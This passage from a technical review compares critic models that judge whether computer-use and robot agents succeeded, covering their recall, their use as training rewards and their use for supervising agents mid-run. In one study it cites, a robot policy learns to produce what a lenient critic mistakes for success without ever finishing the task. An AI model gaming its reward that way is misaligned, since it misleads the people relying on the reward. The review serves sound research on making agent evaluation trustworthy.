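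The team then trained two agents, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 96 synthetic phone tasks, changing only the critic that supplied the rewards. The table shows, as percentages, each critic's recalls on the 1,409 runs and the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld after training. Failure recall is calculated from the published figures.

| Source of the rewards | Success recall | Failure recall | 4B agent | 8B agent |
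|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SEAgent's trained critic | 26 | 97 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| ZeroGUI method, Qwen3-VL-235B | 71 | 88 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69 | 89 | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-235B | 82 | 94 | 51.3 | 54.7 |

Every critic helped, and the most accurate one helped most. But the 4B agent gained 0.8 points from the ZeroGUI critic and 5.6 from the smaller version of OS-Themis, although the two critics have nearly the same recalls.

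The critics' accuracy on the benchmark's phone runs may explain the difference in training results. The ZeroGUI critic recognised 90% of successes and 74% of failures, while the smaller OS-Themis recognised 79% and 93%. Agents improved more when trained with OS-Themis, which missed more successes but accepted fewer failures. SEAgent's critic was stricter still, recognising 97% of failures but only 18% of successes. Compared with the ZeroGUI critic, it improved the 4B agent slightly more and the 8B agent slightly less.

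This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, but the evidence is thin. The gaps between SEAgent and ZeroGUI are about two AndroidWorld tasks in each direction. The critics also differ in ways other than recall, and each figure comes from a single training run.

In a larger experiment with 1,024 tasks, OS-Themis raised the 4B agent's success rate to 55.6%. The method still worked with more tasks, but Li and colleagues did not train with another critic at that scale, so a weaker one might also have worked.

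They also tested filtering on 15,110 phone runs they had collected. Fine-tuning on all of the runs made both agents worse. Fine-tuning only on the runs that OS-Themis accepted raised AndroidWorld success by 6.9 points for the 4B agent and 5.0 points for the 8B agent. Runs chosen by the ZeroGUI critic, or by the critic from an earlier project, DigiRL, helped less.

Bad examples can do measurable harm in training, at least when nobody filters them out. How the harm grows with the share of failures is still unknown. A direct test would replace clean training examples with known failures in steps, keeping the size of the training set constant. Andrade and colleagues argue that fine-tuning would probably suffer from wrong acceptances, but their main experiments test other uses of verdicts.

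OS-Themis can be too strict on unfamiliar data. On the web runs that Lù and colleagues collected, its precision was 76%, higher than that of any critic in their original study, but it recognised only 54% of the successes. Li and colleagues suggest that many of those runs lack the written reasoning that OS-Themis relies on.

### Adjusting the reward for known errors

A developer who can't get a better critic might try to correct for its mistakes. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this with a small critic, Qwen2-VL-7B, which received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They measured its error rates on a separate set of labelled tasks and replaced each verdict $\tilde{r}$ with

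$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \alpha}{\rho - \alpha}$$

With the OSWorld recalls used above, an accepted run would get a reward of 1.05 and a rejected run −0.62. Over many runs, the average reward would then be 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones, as with a perfect critic.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained the agent, UI-TARS, either as one model shared across three operating systems or as a separate model for each. The table shows success rates in percent.

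| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Shared model, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Shared model, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Raw verdicts improved the agent on all three benchmarks. The paper's conclusion states that they slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but this contradicts its table. According to the published error rates, the Linux critic recognised only 48% of successes and 75% of failures, yet the separate Linux model gained 13.5 points from the critic's raw verdicts. A poor critic can evidently still be useful if it is right more often than chance.

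The correction added 5.1 points on average for the separate models, but removing bias seems unlikely to explain that gain. Within one operating system, the formula scales and shifts every verdict by the same amounts, so a wrongly accepted run still gets the same reward as a real success. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change doesn't affect the average direction of training. It can still change the size of the updates and make training more stable, and some of the gain may be chance.

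For the shared model, the correction formula changes the balance between operating systems because each has its own error rates, but it added only 1.6 points. The formula also assumes that the error rates stay fixed while the agent improves.

### OS-Shepherd and its training labels

Sun and colleagues instead trained a better critic. Labelling 1,019 runs by hand had taken about 800 hours, and they needed a training set a hundred times as large, so they used models to label the new data. They gathered 321,631 verdicts from strong critics on runs by a variety of agents, and varied which screenshots the critics received. They kept a run only if nearly all its verdicts agreed, including all those from the strongest critics. About 85% of the runs passed.

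The result is OS-Shepherd-100K, a public collection of verdicts with written reasoning. Sun and colleagues used it to fine-tune two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 96,600 examples.

After this stage, the models still accepted many false successes, so the team collected about 3,100 more runs. Most were false successes that the fine-tuned model judged wrongly in its standard setting but sometimes got right when sampled repeatedly. In a short round of reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer.

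The table shows the change in percent on the *OSReward* runs and on the hard subset.

| Critic | Success recall, all | Failure recall, all | Success recall, hard | Failure recall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 59.9 | 97.7 | 14.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 92.4 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 85.0 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 60.1 |

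The 9B model catches far more failures but misses more successes. Its balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 86% on all runs and from 56% to 62% on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mainly raised failure recall and lowered success recall.

If an agent succeeded 22% of the time, as in the OSWorld example, the original 9B model would produce a training set in which 59% of the runs were failures. With OS-Shepherd-9B, the share would be 36%. Sun and colleagues evaluated only the verdicts and did not test whether agents trained on them would improve.

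### Can agreement hide a shared mistake?

The filter removes only runs on which the critics disagree, so a failed run that all of them judge successful enters the training set labelled as a success.

The *OSReward* results give a rough estimate of how often critics agree on a wrong label. Two top critics agree on about 86% of runs and are both wrong on about 4% of all runs, so roughly 5% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 1.5%. More critics and a stricter rule should lower the error rate, but slowly if the critics keep failing on the same cases. The runs in the training set may also be easier or harder than those in the benchmark.

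Since most strong critics make more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, the mislabelled runs are probably mostly failures labelled as successes. The reinforcement learning stage can't correct these errors, because its rewards come from the same agreed labels. Sun and colleagues say the labels proved reliable in practice, but they don't report an error rate from a human check.

OS-Shepherd's scores are consistent with it having inherited some errors from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced most of the reasoning it learned to imitate. Gemini recognises 62% of the hard failures, and OS-Shepherd recognises 58% or 60%, depending on its size. The original models recognise only 14% and 37%, so any shared errors in the labels did not prevent a large improvement.

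### The price of 51,200 verdicts

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict for every attempt. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Human labellers would need about 40,000 hours to give as many verdicts at the pace they worked for the benchmark.

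Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose critic, would produce 51,200 verdicts for about $100 at the published price for judging the benchmark. Its balanced accuracy is slightly higher than OS-Shepherd-9B's, at 88% against 86% on all runs and 65% against 62% on the hard ones.

Gemini 3 Flash is more lenient, however. It accepts 20% of all failures and 56% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 42% for OS-Shepherd-9B. In the filtering example, failures would make up 43% of the training set instead of 36%. OS-Shepherd's main advantages at this price are that it is stricter and that developers can run it on their own machines.

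### Nearly no wrong acceptances, at a price

The Universal Verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) writes a marking scheme from the task alone, before it receives the agent's run. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each item in the scheme and examines the highest-scoring ones. If the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the screenshots take precedence. A separate step checks for unrequested side effects.

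The paper compares it with two older critics on two sets of web runs by Fara-7B, a small agent. The paper's own experts labelled the 140 runs in the first set, and outside annotators labelled the 106 in the second. The table gives the percentage of failures accepted, then the percentage of successes missed.

| Critic | Model | 140 runs | 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 / 24 | 60 / 12 |
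| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 44 | 28 / 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 33 | 40 / 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 57 | 26 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 32 | 8 / 31 |

After the older critics were moved to GPT-5.2, they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier, also using GPT-5.2, accepted fewer failures than either, but it still rejected almost a third of the successes.

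The 8% is a better guide to new data than the 1%, because the developers refined the system over 32 rounds of testing on the set that gave the 1%. But if the agent is weak, even an 8% rate can let in many failed runs relative to successful ones. The published scores imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier would then have accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of a training set chosen this way would be failed runs.

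People can be lenient too. When the outside annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The paper attributes the changes to failures they had missed at first, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

The developers also asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write the verifier's prompts from scratch. It took 5% of the expert's time and reached about 70% of the expert's quality, measured by agreement with the human labels. When it started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it improved them, under a rule that any change that increased wrong acceptances had to be undone.

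### Judging from a video

The critics described so far receive at least some text from the agent or a selection of screenshots. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ExeVRM, a critic that receives only the instruction and a video with one frame per step. Consecutive screens are mostly identical, so the system drops unchanged parts, along with large uniform areas, to leave room for small details at higher resolution.

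The training set for ExeVRM-8B has about 53,000 videos. Many come from successful demonstrations, so GPT-5.2 wrote plausible but wrong instructions for some of them to create failures. On a balanced test set of 789 videos, ExeVRM-8B recognised 88% of successes and, by calculation, 82% of failures. The model it started from, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 50% of successes and 86% of failures. Training therefore corrected a model that was too strict, the opposite of what happened with OS-Shepherd.

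GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to reject a success than to accept a failure on these videos. GPT-5.2 recognised 67% of successes and 84% of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 57% and 89%. This would fit the idea that an agent's written account makes critics more likely to accept. But many of the failures show someone competently doing a different task, and some critics in *AgentHorizon* readily accepted such runs without any account from an agent.

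ExeVRM also loses its lead on the part of the test that uses real agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks. Its accuracy there was 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2's and below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84.6%. Song and colleagues did not use its verdicts to train an agent.

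## Guiding agents during and between attempts, on screens and in robots

A critic can also help an agent without retraining it, by commenting on its work while the agent can still correct it. If the critic objects, the agent revises or starts again. A wrong acceptance leaves the mistake uncorrected, and a wrong objection can make the agent abandon a run that was going well.

### Supervising web and desktop agents

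Andrade and colleagues tried this on VisualWebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both agent and critic. The agent had at most 30 steps, and the critic stepped in whenever the agent tried to stop. On OSWorld, the agent was UI-TARS-1.5, with up to 50 steps, and the critic checked its progress every five steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. In the Self-Grounded Verification (SGV) version, the critic first writes down how people usually do the task.

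| | VisualWebArena | Tokens used, VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45 | 1× | 22 |
| With the ordinary critic | 46 | 1.5× | 24 |
| With SGV | 54 | 2.2× | 27 |

The 9-point gain on VisualWebArena is about 80 of the 910 tasks, too many to be chance. The ordinary critic's 1-point gain could easily be noise. On OSWorld the SGV critic probably helped, but before rounding it was only about two points ahead of the ordinary critic, or eight of 369 tasks, which is too small a difference to show which critic is better. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on VisualWebArena, the agent completed 36% of the tasks alone, 36% with the ordinary critic and 39% with SGV.

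Andrade and colleagues point out that 54% is 20 points above the best earlier agent on VisualWebArena. Their agent achieves more than half of that lead without any critic, and the earlier agents presumably faced the websites' original faults.

### What became of the objections

The team also traced what happened to each VisualWebArena task after the critic's verdict. The ordinary critic endorsed flawed behaviour in 30% of the tasks. With SGV, correct objections turned 10% of the tasks from failures into successes. The SGV critic wrongly rejected another 7.4%, but the agent still succeeded on most of these, and only 0.8% of all tasks went from success to failure. The net gain of 9.2 points matches the rise from 45% to 54%. (An appendix gives 14% for the rescued tasks and 35% for the endorsed failures. Those figures don't fit the overall gain, whether one reads them as shares of all tasks or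 of the failed ones.)

So wrong objections did little harm. Pan and colleagues had suspected the opposite when they used verdicts to trigger retries, probably because their agent had to start over, whereas this one kept its work. This agent's prompt also showed the feedback next to its previous response and let it decide whether to revise.

In one run, the agent clicked the first option on the page and gave the right answer. The critic objected that it had not searched for the product. The agent searched and gave the same answer, and the critic then objected that it had not opened the product's page. The agent opened the page and gave the same answer a third time. In another run, an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania would have been correct, but the critic demanded the cheapest option across both states. The agent ran out of steps while trying to get back to Ohio.

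Correct objections often failed to help either. In one case, the critic rightly advised the agent to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review. The agent responded with a series of bad moves and never recovered.

The two critics differed a lot in how often their correct objections rescued a task. The agent alone failed on 55% of the tasks. If the ordinary critic endorsed the failures on 30% of the tasks, it must have objected to the failures on about 25%, yet the success rate rose by only one point. Unless its wrong objections were far more harmful than SGV's, well under one in ten of its correct objections rescued a task. If the SGV critic caught 71% of failures, as it did on finished runs, it would have objected to failures on about 39% of the tasks. It rescued 10% of the tasks, or roughly one in four of those it correctly objected to.

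SGV's higher failure recall therefore can't be the whole explanation. The additional failures it catches may be easier to repair. For example, one agent had found a product close to the request but not the cheapest one, and it only needed to go back and sort the list. The failures that even a lenient critic notices are more likely to be runs that had gone badly wrong. A critic with a written description of the task may also give better advice. An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving the agent each critic's rejection without the advice.

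### Trying again from the start

Andrade and colleagues also tested Reflexion, a method for retrying tasks. After each attempt, the agent receives a verdict, writes a short reflection on what it did, and starts the task afresh with its reflections in the prompt. Three rounds with verdicts from the scripted checkers raised success on VisualWebArena by up to 21 points. With the ordinary critic, the agent improved a little and then levelled off. With SGV, it gained up to 10.4 points.

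The reflection prompt includes the verdict and asks the agent why it succeeded or failed. After a wrong acceptance, the agent misses a correction and also has to explain why a failed strategy worked, and that explanation goes into its next attempt. The team noticed that agents tended to agree with their own earlier runs even during reflection, so they changed the prompt to make the agent first list possible reasons for the outcome.

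The 21 points are a ceiling that no critic is likely to reach, because the scripts also do the final grading and so never reject an answer that they would later pass. A critic that is stricter than the scripts loses points, even when the user would have agreed with the critic.

### A robot arm hangs up a wrench

The third experiment used robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the hardest one, the arm has to insert an L-shaped hook into a base and then hang a wrench on the hook. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, a model trained on recorded demonstrations to generate short sequences of movements. Each attempt lasted at most 700 time steps, and every 20 steps the critic received the task description, the first image and the latest one. If it judged the arm to be off track, the policy generated a new sequence.

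This policy can't read advice. An objection only makes it draw another sequence, with no hint of what was wrong with the last one.

The full task succeeded in 24% of rollouts without a critic, 16% with the ordinary critic and 32% with SGV. These samples are small, since Andrade and colleagues ran 50 rollouts for each.

| | Neither part done | Hook only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 16 | 22 | 12 |
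| With the ordinary critic | 11 | 31 | 8 |
| With SGV | 14 | 20 | 16 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. If the critic had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 16 successes would appear about half the time, and a gap as large as the one between 12 and 8 would appear nearly as often. A gap as large as the one between 8 and 16 would appear about one time in ten. Reliably detecting a true rise from 24% to 32% would take roughly 500 rollouts per condition.

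The number of new movement sequences gives another reason to doubt that the ordinary critic made the robot perform worse. The paper reports 88 for the policy alone, 89 with the ordinary critic and 96 with SGV. The ordinary critic hardly ever intervened, so it had little opportunity to do damage. Its leniency would explain why the robot didn't improve, but not why its performance fell.

### Untrained judges of robot attempts

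*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides much more data on how well models judge robots, but only for finished attempts. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which feature real robots. Three-quarters of the failures happened without anyone staging or constructing them. Thirteen models received the instruction and either a video or still frames, and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

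The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Five models built specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Accuracy depended most on the kind of evidence a task required. Models were nearly always right when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. But none got above 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is in it.

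Navasardyan and colleagues analysed the models' written reasoning and found that the models systematically predicted success when the video was ambiguous. More reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the images to the spot that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure the size of this bias toward success. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

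Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) show in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* how much harm acceptance bias can do when a model's verdicts serve as rewards. They prompted a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated arm had completed its task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object. They then trained a policy to assemble a nut using these verdicts as its only reward. In five training runs, the reward rose as the policy learned to produce what the model mistook for success, but the arm never completed the task.

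Their remedy is a better prompt. A second model rewrites the task instruction, using three to ten labelled demonstrations, and the system keeps the wording $p$ with the highest score on

$$\text{failure recall}(p) + 0.01 \times \text{success recall}(p)$$

One point of failure recall counts as much as a hundred points of success recall, so a prompt that makes the critic reject everything scores 1.00, only 0.01 less than a perfect prompt. The search rarely escapes such a prompt, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it from several starting points. The rewritten instructions led to better policies in simulation and also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. As in *CUARewardBench*, rewording the prompt was enough to make an unchanged model less lenient.

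A vision-language model can also declare success too early when it both runs the robot and checks the result. *MotorMind* (2026) gives one model both jobs without training it for either. Most of the remaining errors come from the model misjudging where things are in the image and declaring the task complete too soon.

### Choosing among candidate actions

A critic can also pick the best of several proposals instead of giving objections. In *Think Twice, Act Once* by Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), a simulated household robot proposes 16 actions at each step, such as picking up an apple or going to a table. The critic judges each proposal five times, and the robot carries out the one with the most approvals.

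The robot ran on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When an untrained copy of the same model served as the critic, success went from 65% to 64% on the LangR benchmark and stayed at 44% on the EB-ALFRED benchmark. After training on mistakes generated by a larger model, the critic raised success to 71% and 49%, respectively. A small Gemma model showed the same pattern.

The untrained critic failed even though it usually had a good option to choose. OpenAI's o3 judged at least one of ten proposals correct 89% of the time, but o3 is itself a critic here and may be too generous.

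The paper reports how often the robot succeeded but not how often the critic approved right and wrong actions, so we can't tell whether the untrained critic was lenient. Leniency could affect even ranking in this design, because each judgement is a yes or no. If a critic approves nearly everything, most proposals get five out of five and the choice among them becomes arbitrary. The critic in *GAIA*, which ranked clicks by the probability of "correct", could still separate such proposals. Both untrained critics were very small models, so the result may not hold for a large one.

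In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a large model, Gemini 3, on finer differences. They showed it two images of a robot at work and asked which was closer to the goal. It was right 54.7% of the time in eight simulated kitchen tasks and 55.4% of the time on real-robot recordings, while guessing would give 50%. Like the paired answers that Men and colleagues used, this test can't reveal acceptance bias. But a critic that can't tell a firm grip from one that is a millimetre off will be unreliable whether it tends to accept or reject.

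A small Qwen model, trained on successes and failures of the robot's own policy, was right more than 90% of the time. Sudhakar and colleagues then used such a critic to steer a real arm. At each decision, a video model predicted how five candidate movements would end, and the critic compared the predicted images in pairs. Over three tasks with 50 trials each, the arm succeeded 56 times with the critic, up from 40 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Generating the five videos took about 25 seconds on eight high-end processors, so this method is far too slow for most real work.

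### How often to check

Andrade and colleagues checked UI-TARS every five steps because it tended to quickly reach states it could not recover from. For comparison, they also ran each critic both ways.

| Tasks completed (%) | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary critic, at the end | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary critic, every five steps | 24.3 | 46.9 |
| SGV, at the end | 24.9 | 54.0 |
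| SGV, every five steps | 26.5 | 54.9 |

More frequent checks did better in every comparison, but by no more than 1.6 points. The effect differed between programs. With SGV, checking every five steps instead of at the end raised success in the email program Thunderbird from 36% to 47%, but lowered it in the presentation program Impress from 35% to 29%.

One might have expected frequent checks to backfire. If a critic wrongly objects to a good run with probability $e$ each time, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one wrong objection in $k$ checks is

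$$1 - (1-e)^k$$

The SGV critic wrongly rejected 16% of the successful runs on VisualWebArena. At that rate, six checks would interrupt 65% of successful runs at least once if the errors were independent. The real share is probably lower, since a critic's errors tend to fall on the same runs, and it may judge unfinished work by a different standard. The checks did no damage, presumably mainly because this agent, unlike others, coped well with wrong objections.

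### An accurate critic can make an agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that reads only text to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail. On new tasks, it rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

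On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, even the best intervention method lowered the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. The GLM-4.7 agent lost nothing, and the Qwen-3-8B agent lost about two percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with some simple bookkeeping. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

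$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. For the MiniMax agent, disruptions outweighed recoveries by 7.3 to 1, so it would have to fail on about 88% of its tasks before intervention paid off. It failed on 36% of the HotPotQA questions. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents failed most of the time, interventions helped slightly, by 2.8 points at best with Qwen.

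The same calculation for SGV on VisualWebArena gives an $r$ of about 18% (10 of 55) and a $d$ of about 2% (0.8 of 45). At those rates, the critic would help any agent that fails on more than about 9% of its tasks. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because Andrade and colleagues followed each run through the critic's verdict, whereas Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs with and without the critic. Some tasks change outcome between runs anyway, which inflates their $r$ and $d$ but can't explain a loss of 26 points.

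The agents also received very different help. On VisualWebArena, the critic gave specific advice when the agent judged its task complete. In *The Intervention Paradox*, the critic interrupted work in progress and only issued a warning or undid a step. A lenient critic can be safer for an agent that copes badly with interruptions, because it interrupts less.

A similar rule seems to apply to steering robots. Across 18 simulated kitchen tasks, the trained critic of Sudhakar and colleagues raised average success from 43.6% to 49.5%. But success fell on four of the five tasks that the robot already completed more than two-thirds of the time. In moving things from the sink to the counter, for example, it fell from 89% to 76%. All four were pick-and-place tasks, so the type of task may explain the drops. However, success rose from 12% to 18% in taking things out of a drawer, the only pick-and-place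 task in the set that the robot did poorly.

A critic can also score well on a test and still be weak at telling success from failure, the one ability that matters in use. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a version of their critic only on successful runs. In simulation, it still picked the better image 89% of the time, mostly by recognising which of two moments in a good run came later, but it was much weaker when it had to tell a success from a failure. On the real arm, a critic trained this way barely helped. The robot picked up a Lego brick in 12 of 50 trials, compared with 11 without a critic and 16 with the critic also trained on failures.

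Vasudev and colleagues suggest that developers find out which case applies before deploying a critic by running about 50 tasks with and without it to estimate $r$ and $d$. Fifty tasks are enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but not to measure a small gain. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent succeeded on only about 11% of the tasks, or five or six per run, so the estimate of $d$ (56%) is based on very few cases.
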